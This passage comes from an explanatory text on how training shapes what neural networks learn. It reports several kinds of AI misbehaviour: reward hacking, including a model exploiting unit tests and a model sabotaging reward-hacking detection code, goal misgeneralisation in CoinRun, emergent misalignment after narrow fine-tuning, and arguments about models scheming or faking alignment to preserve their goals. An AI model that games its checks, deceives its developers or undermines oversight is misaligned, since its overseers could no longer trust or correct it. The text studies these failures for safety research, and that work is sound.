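A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the right feature. Kirichenko and others retrained only the last layer of their Waterbirds network from scratch, using held-out images with equal numbers from each of the four groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while the weighted average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's gender, the same method raised the worst group's accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

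The hidden layers therefore contained most of the information needed to recognise the birds, and the original last layer gave it too little weight. This is compatible with Shah's result, because randomising a feature shows whether the output depends on it, not whether the hidden layers represent it. But the repair requires people to know what the shortcut is and collect examples where it fails. The network had also trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so it may have learned some of the useful features before training on Waterbirds.

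Other repairs try to make the network learn more features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on Waterbirds depend on only a few directions in their input. They trained a series of models, each on features that the earlier ones had not used, and combined them. The combined model was much more robust to random noise in the images. Stopping training earlier might also help if a network will be fine-tuned later. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) hypothesises that training to a very low loss strengthens the reliance on a few features and makes a network harder to adapt.

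### How the optimiser changes the order

Unlike gradient descent, Muon does not learn strong patterns first. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses an idealised version of Muon, called spectral descent, on a two-layer linear network. Every pattern grows at the same speed, and a pattern of strength s takes time proportional to √s to learn, so weak patterns are complete first. A pattern of strength 10 takes about 3.2 times as long as one of strength 1, whereas under gradient descent the weaker one takes far longer. Spectral descent also avoids the saddles, which helps explain why Muon is fast.

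SGD favours whichever feature is stronger, so it helps when the reliable feature is stronger than the shortcut and hurts when it is weaker. To test this, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits with one added pixel, whose position also indicated the label. They then tested the network on digits without the pixel, and on digits where the pixel indicated the wrong label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mainly on the digit for much longer than Muon did, and its best accuracy on plain digits was higher. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better.

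Learning everything at once may also prevent a network from learning what different tasks have in common. In another experiment, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, with the same underlying rule for all 49 combinations. SGD and spectral descent both perfectly fitted the 14 combinations used in training, but only the network trained with SGD worked on the other 35. SGD's solution in the shared layer had rank four, matching the four items in the task, while spectral descent's had a much higher rank.

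Dragutinović and colleagues saw the same difference in a small transformer that counted round a circle of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. They trained it on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested it on −2. Trained with SGD, it did nearly as well on −2 as on 2, but trained with Muon, it did badly on −2.

They chose these tasks to reveal a weakness, and the models were tiny. They also cite work by Yuxing Liu and others in which GPT-2 memorised more with Muon than with Adam or SGD, but they leave open how Muon affects larger models. SGD is not a ready alternative, because engineers do not yet know how to train large models stably with it. Learning all patterns at the same speed also helps with rare ones, and Muon's largest gain over AdamW in tests by Akhtar and colleagues came on imbalanced image data. In follow-up experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues, controlling the order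 in which the weights learned helped Muon find the shared rule, but presenting the data in a planned order did not.

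## Models that fit their training but pursue a different goal

An image classifier that relies on a shortcut mislabels some pictures when the shortcut fails. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns to act, a similar failure can produce an agent that skilfully does something its developers never intended. Training alone cannot rule this out, because the gradient depends on what the model did and how well it scored, and several different goals can lead to the same actions.

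### How reward changes the weights

A policy π_θ(y|x) gives the probability that a model with weights θ produces output y for input x. The output may be a written answer or a series of moves in a game. If R(x, y) is the reward for that output, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) R(x, y)

The policy gradient follows in three steps:

1. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π_θ(y|x).
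2. Since ∇π = π∇log π, this equals the average of R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) over the model's own outputs.
3. Training can therefore sample an output, score it and update the weights by θ ← θ + η R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x).

The sign is positive because the update is meant to increase reward. Engineers usually subtract a baseline from R, such as the average reward for that input. The update then makes outputs that score above the baseline more likely and the others less likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes PPO, RLOO and GRPO, three common methods for language models, as ways of maximising expected reward by such updates.

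The reward enters the update only as a number that multiplies a gradient. The model need not receive that number as an input or represent it anywhere. In the simplest version, the same number multiplies the gradient for every token of a successful answer, including any bad reasoning that came before the right result.

Training can make one strategy much more likely and another less likely even when both earn the same reward. Suppose a model has a separately adjustable score for each of three strategies, and chooses each strategy with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The first two always earn a reward of 1 and start at 10% and 5%. The third earns nothing and starts at 85%. By the time small, exact gradient steps have reduced the third to 1%, the first has risen to about 95% and the second has fallen to about 4%.

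The model ends up using the first strategy because it uses that strategy more often at the start, so training reinforces it more. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes this as a rich-get-richer effect. The result of reinforcement learning can therefore depend heavily on what the model tended to do beforehand.

### Does a model trained on reward pursue reward?

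In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues against the common assumption that a capable agent trained on reward will come to seek reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward.

Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button if none contributed to the action. The robot may later learn what the button does and still have no tendency to press it. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish.

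Turner argues that training that selects for high reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He is replying to the objection that training selects for high reward, so it should find the agents that care about reward most. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success yet produced people with many other aims.

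This reply shows that reward need not become a model's goal, but it still might. If completing the task and receiving reward always occur together in training, the data are consistent with either being the goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this ambiguity when it treats reward tampering, where an agent interferes with its own reward, as a case of learning the wrong goal.

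Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy require the agent to explore thoroughly. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so these theorems do not establish that real agents will learn such a policy. He later added that his essay concerns policy-gradient methods in which the agent does not plan with a model of its environment.

The hardest case for the argument is a language model, because it is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts. In the three-strategy example, a strategy that starts with zero probability can never become more likely, but one that starts with a small probability can. Pretraining may provide that small probability. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

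*Physics of RL* (2026) reports that reward-seeking reasoning has since emerged in practice without anyone deliberately training it, and offers a toy model of when to expect it. In the model, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about how the grader works or relies on task-specific skills, and both approaches improve with use. In a single environment, the task-specific skill often improves so quickly that reasoning about the grader brings no advantage. With many environments, each can reinforce the same habit of reasoning about the grader, while a task-specific skill gets less help from the other environments. The model therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

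That prediction depends on untested assumptions, above all that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills do. One commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers widely but has nothing to do with seeking reward.

In a review of Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi agreed that reward is not by definition a model's goal, but he considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely. He cited Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model that exploited the unit tests meant to check its code. Such behaviour shows that training can reinforce cheating, but not whether the model was pursuing the reward, trying to pass the test or repeating a habit that had worked before.

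### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal.

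Their best-known test used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right end.

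A policy with two weights shows how this can happen. It moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁c + 2w₂, and c is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. A positive w₂ makes the agent more likely to move right wherever the coin is. The coin is on the right throughout training, so every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2). If the weights start at zero and training stops when the agent moves right 99% of the time, the final weights are about (0.92, 1.84). With the coin on the left, the agent still moves right 94% of the time.

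If the coin is instead the stronger signal, so that z = 2w₁c + w₂, the same training produces an agent that moves right only 6% of the time when the coin is on the left. Both agents earned the same reward in training. They behave differently because of how strongly each feature affects the output, which is part of the inductive bias.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and that doing so in more levels helped further. A likely reason is that an agent which already succeeds on the ordinary levels gets almost no gradient from them, since its reward there is no higher than the baseline. Most of the update then comes from the levels with a randomly placed coin, provided the agent sometimes finds the coin in them.

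An agent that gets a moved coin often does so by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin in passing. Success rates alone can make an agent seem to pursue the coin when it hardly does. An agent that had first explored 50 levels of the new kind, without any information about reward, got the coin in 71.70%.

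*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, reproduced the original result. It also found that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Varying the location worked less easily in a maze where a mouse has to reach cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a region in the upper right corner, and the mouse kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

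Other tests show how hard it is to predict what an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They trained another agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

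These results suggest that an agent may have no single goal. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward during training, and they learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic's estimate was highest at the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no clear difference to it. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there.

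### When the reward itself is wrong

In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent earns a high reward for behaviour its developers do not want. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by noting that a reward hacker does well on the training reward, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal does badly on it in the new environment.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how Borja Ibarz and others trained an agent in 2018 to play Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward gave credit for states that usually led to success, including the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. The maze agent that collected keys also treated a means as an end, but its reward was correct, and more varied mazes could expose the error. More training of the same kind with the faulty reward would only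 have reinforced the error.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a faulty reward in language-model training. Feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make their answers more accurate. Reports in 2026 documented reward hacking by leading laboratories' agents in real use, but they do not show which part of training caused it.

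Both problems can occur in the same system, and some cases are hard to classify. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained language models with a reward that was confounded with the answer's position in a multiple-choice list. This resembles CoinRun, where the coin was confounded with its position. The training also decoupled the models' written reasoning from the answers they selected. The change carried over to data they had not trained on, and further training without the position bias reversed it only unevenly.

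### Newer tests of the same failure

Goal misgeneralisation still appears in more recent game experiments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used an updated version of the keys-and-chests game with at most three reachable chests in each test level, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had more than it could use. The researchers measured this excess separately from the reward and found that when the mouse scored poorly, it was still competently collecting keys.

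One proposed remedy is to train for minimax regret instead of average reward. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets, and minimax regret training tries to make the largest such gap as small as possible. Suppose only one training level in 1,000 separates the intended goal from a substitute. An agent that fails on that level loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, but minimax regret training gives the level full weight. This can help only if the available levels include some that separate the goals.

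Language-model agents can show similar behaviour, although the cause is less clear. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed an agent in small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached its destination every time. But keys also influenced its path when they were useless. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games from its training data. This failure is related to the one in CoinRun but does not replicate it, because the researchers stated the goal in the prompt instead of training the agent with a reward for reaching it.

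Modern models go through several stages of training, each of which could favour a different goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this by training agents to pursue first one object and then another, and recording which they prefer when both are present. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the training situations fit two substantially different goals equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The proof does not establish how likely this is.

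### Good behaviour for strategic reasons

The CoinRun agent behaved well in training because running right happened to bring it to the coin. A more capable model might behave well deliberately, so that training would not change its goals. Evan Hubinger and others described this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They used the term mesa-optimisation for a trained model's internal search for options that score well on its own objective. If that objective differed from the training objective and the model understood its situation, it could have a reason to deceive its developers. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

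Joe Carlsmith examined the arguments at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer, roughly, is a model that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. He thinks much of the case for expecting schemers comes down to a counting argument:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches far enough into the future, because good behaviour in training serves all of them.
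3. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward.
4. Other things equal, SGD should therefore be expected to select a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument. In his view, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Scheming means behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. To scheme, a model must know that it is in training and be able to plan around this, which no CoinRun agent could do. It must also have a reason to scheme. Carlsmith notes that the usual argument assumes good behaviour now will preserve the model's goals, and that those goals will later have enough power behind them to make scheming worthwhile. If further training would change the goals anyway, the model no longer has that reason to behave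 well.

Where the conditions hold, however, the remedy that worked in CoinRun, more varied training, would not reveal which goal a model has. Levels with a moved coin expose an agent that only runs right, but a competent schemer would fetch the coin there too, whatever it ultimately wanted.

### What should be counted

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to the last step because the same reasoning would predict that SGD produces networks that overfit, which in practice it usually does not. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so more functions overfit than generalise.

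One network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions fit all 992 examples, and nearly all of those give useless answers to the other pairs. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise.

Networks can also represent the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and others, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training set and badly on held-out data, and found that these networks were close in weight space to the ones ordinary SGD reaches. The parody therefore refutes any argument that gives every function, or every goal, an equal chance.

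Defenders of the counting argument reply that functions shouldn't be counted equally. In the comments on the essay, Hubinger and John Wentworth both argued for a corrected version. One reply there is that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights, which is the idea behind the volume hypothesis. This reverses the parody's conclusion, because solutions that generalise can take up more volume in weight space than those that overfit. Anyone arguing for schemers then has to show that schemers also take up more of that space.

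The result of that comparison depends on how many bits of the weights each design has to fix, which is unknown for both. If a network's weights amount to N bits, a design that fixes k of them leaves 2^(N−k) possible settings, so each extra free bit doubles the number. Suppose all the candidates share the same ability to plan, and that specifying the intended goal takes 100 bits. A schemer's goal can be nearly anything, so it takes few bits to specify, but a schemer also needs a rule that turns a distant goal into good behaviour now. If that rule takes 40 bits, schemers are about 2^60 times as numerous as models with the intended goal. If the rule takes 100 bits and the intended goal takes 40, models with the intended goal are more numerous by about the same factor.

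Nobody has measured either description length in a real network. Pretraining could shorten the description of the intended goal, if the model already has accurate concepts of what people want. It could also shorten the description of strategic deception, which human writing discusses extensively. Even reliable measurements would not settle which one training favours, because SGD does not simply reach solutions in proportion to their volume in parameter space.

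The parody also has a limit, because the addition network's new problems came from the same source as its training examples, while a schemer is supposed to behave differently only when circumstances change. The BERT runs showed that models that agree on familiar data can differ widely elsewhere, so good generalisation on the training source is weak evidence about behaviour in situations outside training. CoinRun provides some evidence on the other side. With 2% of the coins moved, the agents learned to go for the coin rather than follow one of the many strange rules that would also have fitted those levels.

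Belrose and Pope also question whether there are separate goals to count. The counting argument treats a model as a general engine for achieving goals, into which training inserts one goal. They expect SGD to produce many situation-dependent habits instead, because a fully general engine would have to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal. Even an explicit internal objective need not govern behaviour. In their example, a hospital system uses a language model to generate many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans, it would pick odd ones that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre, rather than a plot to abolish lawsuits.

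The CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic disagreed, fits the view that a model is a collection of habits. But one of those habits can be planning, and developers increasingly train models to carry out long tasks. The objection therefore weakens the idea that a model has a single, randomly chosen goal more than it weakens the general possibility of strategic behaviour.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of the counting argument does not justify a figure that low, because it only removes one reason for expecting schemers. They also need independent evidence that training disfavours schemers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) defines such arguments partly by the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, and that condition is still the main point in dispute.

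### Simplicity and speed

A related argument is that SGD favours simple models, and schemers can be simpler because almost any goal can motivate scheming, including a very simple one. Carlsmith finds this less persuasive than the counting argument because the difference in simplicity seems small to him. If planning and an understanding of people take up most of a model's capacity, making its goal a few bits shorter barely changes its total complexity. Those bits could still matter if removing each one doubled the volume of parameter space that produces such a model, which is why commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay described counting and simplicity as two forms of the same argument.

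Belrose and Pope answer with another parody, which argues that SGD should prefer overfitting because an overfitting network could give the same output everywhere outside its training set, which is very simple. This parody is less successful than the first because the network would still have to store its 992 memorised sums. That takes about 14,000 bits, at 14.3 bits each, while a rule for addition is short. A schemer has no such list to store, because it can work out what its developers want and do it.

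They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply on a subtle sign that it could escape. Simple experiments show this tendency, but it is less clear that it prevents scheming in a language model, which routinely has to give a completely different answer when one word of a question changes.

A scheming model has to keep track of both its own aims and what it should appear to want, which takes more computation than pursuing the intended goal directly. This extra computation is a reason to think training is less likely to produce schemers. One of the commenters who defended the counting argument accepted this evidence, but thought it might be extremely weak.

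Scheming takes extra computation, and how much this counts against it depends on whether training penalises that computation. A standard transformer performs about the same number of operations for each token whatever it computes, so scheming would not slow it down, though it would use capacity that could have improved its predictions. A model that reasons in writing would need additional tokens to scheme, but these would lower its reward only if developers penalise length or if the extra reasoning leaves too little room to finish the task.

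## Why fine-tuning on narrow data can change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many behaviours, and these behaviours share weights. Correcting one answer can therefore change others, as the kernel JJᵀ describes. Developers can confirm that a model has learned the behaviour in a small dataset and still not know what else has changed.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

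Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version published in *Nature*, reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code over 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The original model never gave misaligned answers to those questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The rate of misaligned answers also varied between models, from almost zero in GPT-4o mini to roughly 5% in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and about 50% in GPT-4.1.

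*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two fine-tuning controls that did not produce broad misalignment. One used secure code. The other used insecure code, but the requests gave an educational reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. The second control shows that insecure code alone is not enough, and suggests that it matters whether the answers make the assistant look deceptive.

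In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of the incorrect datasets caused broad misalignment, while training on the matching correct ones did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than cartoonish ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure.

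Even harmless data can cause some emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found this in *Inoculation Prompting* when they trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

### Why the broad solution wins

A model could learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others asked why training does not produce that model. They first built smaller and cleaner examples of emergent misalignment using LoRA, which freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it:

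W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, so the correction has rank at most r, and α sets its size. According to Wang and colleagues, the Turner team found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and found that a rank-one correction to a single matrix could cause it. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data did not give them a narrowly misaligned model. The result was either broadly misaligned or had not learned the bad medical advice. They succeeded by adding a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the new and original models' answers to non-medical questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training does not find it. They compared the two solutions in two ways:

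- **Efficiency.** They scaled both weight changes to the same norm and measured the loss on the medical data. The broad solution had a lower loss for a given norm. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum critique of how researchers test for the effect, also summarises the finding as a consistently lower loss for the general solution.
- **Stability.** They added random noise to the weight changes. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted towards the broad one.

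A model with three weights shows how a broad change in behaviour can require a smaller change in the weights than a narrow one. Suppose the tendency to give bad advice is 3c + m on medical questions and 3c + f on financial ones. All three weights start at zero, and the training data require a medical tendency of 1. Gradient descent moves c and m in the proportion 3 to 1 and stops at c = 0.3 and m = 0.1, where the financial tendency is 0.9. This is the minimum-norm solution, with norm 0.32. A narrow solution, with m = 1 and the other weights at zero, fits the medical data equally well but has norm 1. Adding a large enough penalty on changes to the financial answers leads training to a narrow solution instead.

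The example assumes that one shared weight strongly influences bad advice of every kind. Wang and colleagues looked for something like this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million.

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen.
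2. They took 1,000 candidates and steered the model with each one, which means adding the feature's direction to the activity in one layer.
3. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly and read the texts that activated them most.

The strongest feature, named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm. Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data were bad, although the model's answers to the test questions showed no misalignment at that level.

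One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. When the fine-tuning data contains bad answers, the gradient strengthens a malicious character because this makes those answers more probable. That character also behaves badly on other subjects, so the model does too. A small amount of fine-tuning on good answers can reverse the change. After 35 steps of four examples each, secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1% and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

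Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which answers the objection that researchers may only be labelling a change after it has happened. The paper proposes that these directions make the broad solution easy to reach.

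Other explanations remain open. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to erosion of safety training. But Wang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning produced about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so erosion cannot be the whole cause. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the model loses its ability to keep characters apart, rather than just giving more weight to a bad one. To test this, it proposes harmful fine-tuning with an added objective that preserves the model's answers when it plays other characters. If the assistant still turned harmful, that would show the shift can happen without the model losing this ability.

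### Subliminal learning

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no visible connection to the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and others told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the model on them. This second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the first model was instead emergently misaligned, the second gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. Cloud and others called this effect subliminal learning.

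A theorem in the same paper explains part of this effect. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ.

1. Let f(θ) list the outputs that the student will imitate, and let J be the matrix of their derivatives at θ₀. The teacher's outputs are then approximately f(θ₀) + JΔ.
2. The student minimises ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + Δ)‖². At θ₀ the gradient is −JᵀJΔ, so the first step changes the student's weights by δ = ηJᵀJΔ.
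3. The inner product of the two changes is Δ·δ = ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative.

To this approximation, the student's step never points against the teacher's change Δ, whatever inputs the student trains on. Their inner product is zero only if Δ does not affect the imitated outputs. If the teacher's change came from one gradient step on its loss L_T, so that Δ = −ε∇L_T(θ₀), the student's step lowers L_T by about (η/ε)‖JΔ‖². The student therefore improves on the teacher's task without training on it.

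The theorem does not guarantee that every trait of the teacher transfers. Suppose the teacher and student start as the same model, with two weights both at zero. The student learns to imitate only the teacher's sum, w₁ + w₂, while a separate behaviour depends only on w₁. If the teacher has moved to (0.2, 0), its sum is 0.2, and with η = 0.5 the student moves to (0.1, 0.1). The student now matches the teacher's sum and has half of its change in w₁. If the teacher has instead moved to (−0.1, 0.3), its sum is again 0.2, so the student makes the same move. The inner product of the teacher's and student's moves is still positive, but the student's w₁ has changed in the opposite direction to the teacher's.

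The result also depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting point. If the student starts at θ₀ + D, its first step is approximately ηJᵀJ(Δ − D), and the inner product with Δ becomes η(‖JΔ‖² − JΔ·JD), which can be negative. In the example, a student that starts at (0.5, 0) lowers both weights by 0.15 because its visible output is too large, whereas the teacher raised w₁. If the two models start from unrelated random weights, even the linear approximation usually fails.

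The derivation assumes a small Δ, one small step of plain gradient descent, and squared error, although a similar argument works for cross-entropy. A teacher that is only given an instruction in its prompt has no weight change, so the theorem does not strictly cover the owl experiment.

In an MNIST experiment closer to the theory's conditions, Cloud and others gave a teacher network extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained it only to classify digits. A student trained only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise then classified over half of the test digits correctly, but this failed when the two networks started from different random weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory by tracing how each step on the extra outputs affects the digit outputs through their shared layers. More extra outputs carry more information about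 how training changed the teacher. Noise works better than structured images because its gradients overlap with those of the digits in more directions. The paper's strict guarantee covers one teacher step on one digit, and longer training adds interactions between examples that can break it.

Transfer weakens when the teacher moves too far from its starting point. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, trained teachers at different learning rates and found that the student's accuracy first rose and then fell as the teacher moved farther. They also ran controls with ordinary neural networks, in which the teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in clothing pictures and the student imitated only its digit outputs on digit images. Convolutional networks transmitted almost none of the confusion, while a narrow fully connected network transmitted about 41% of it. Both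 results are consistent with the theorem, because the size of the effect depends on how much of Δ affects the imitated outputs.

### Disputes about subliminal learning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning in language models is fragile. In their experiments with open models, the preference for an animal was strongest at a middle rank of LoRA (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

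*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with models that have only been pretrained. Transfer did not require LoRA or an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. The teacher and student did not need the same initial weights, data order, training text, size or architecture. Transfer between two models could also depend on which one was the teacher.

Two other studies suggest that transfer between different models is usually weak. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen students named cats in 57% to 80% of answers and the Llama student in a few per cent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting used one random seed.

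*Beyond Owls* (2026) used a Qwen model that had become very good at counting letters as the teacher. Training another copy of Qwen on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved the copy's counting by 16.8 percentage points. The gain was 32.5 points when both models had LoRA only on their attention layers. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

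These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for transfer. Different models can still represent similar things in similar ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes a more specific mechanism for language models, in which the student learns a direction in its internal activity that has the same effect as the teacher's instruction. It found that the student always learned this direction but did not always show the trait in its answers.

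### Reward hacking that spreads

Developers can filter insecure code out of a dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own bad examples. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking could cause emergent misalignment. They first trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then gave it reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the testing software counted as success.

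When a model in one study learned to cheat, its scores rose on every measure of misalignment, although nobody had trained it to behave badly in those tests. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but misalignment remained in tasks where it acted as an agent. The study added documents that made cheating more likely, so it does not show how often this would happen without them.

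Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but scored 0% on their main misalignment test. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently found that misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, but not in runs where they never learned to.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training data, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues first tried this on GPT-4.1, using mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With normal fine-tuning, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals, once the prompt was removed.

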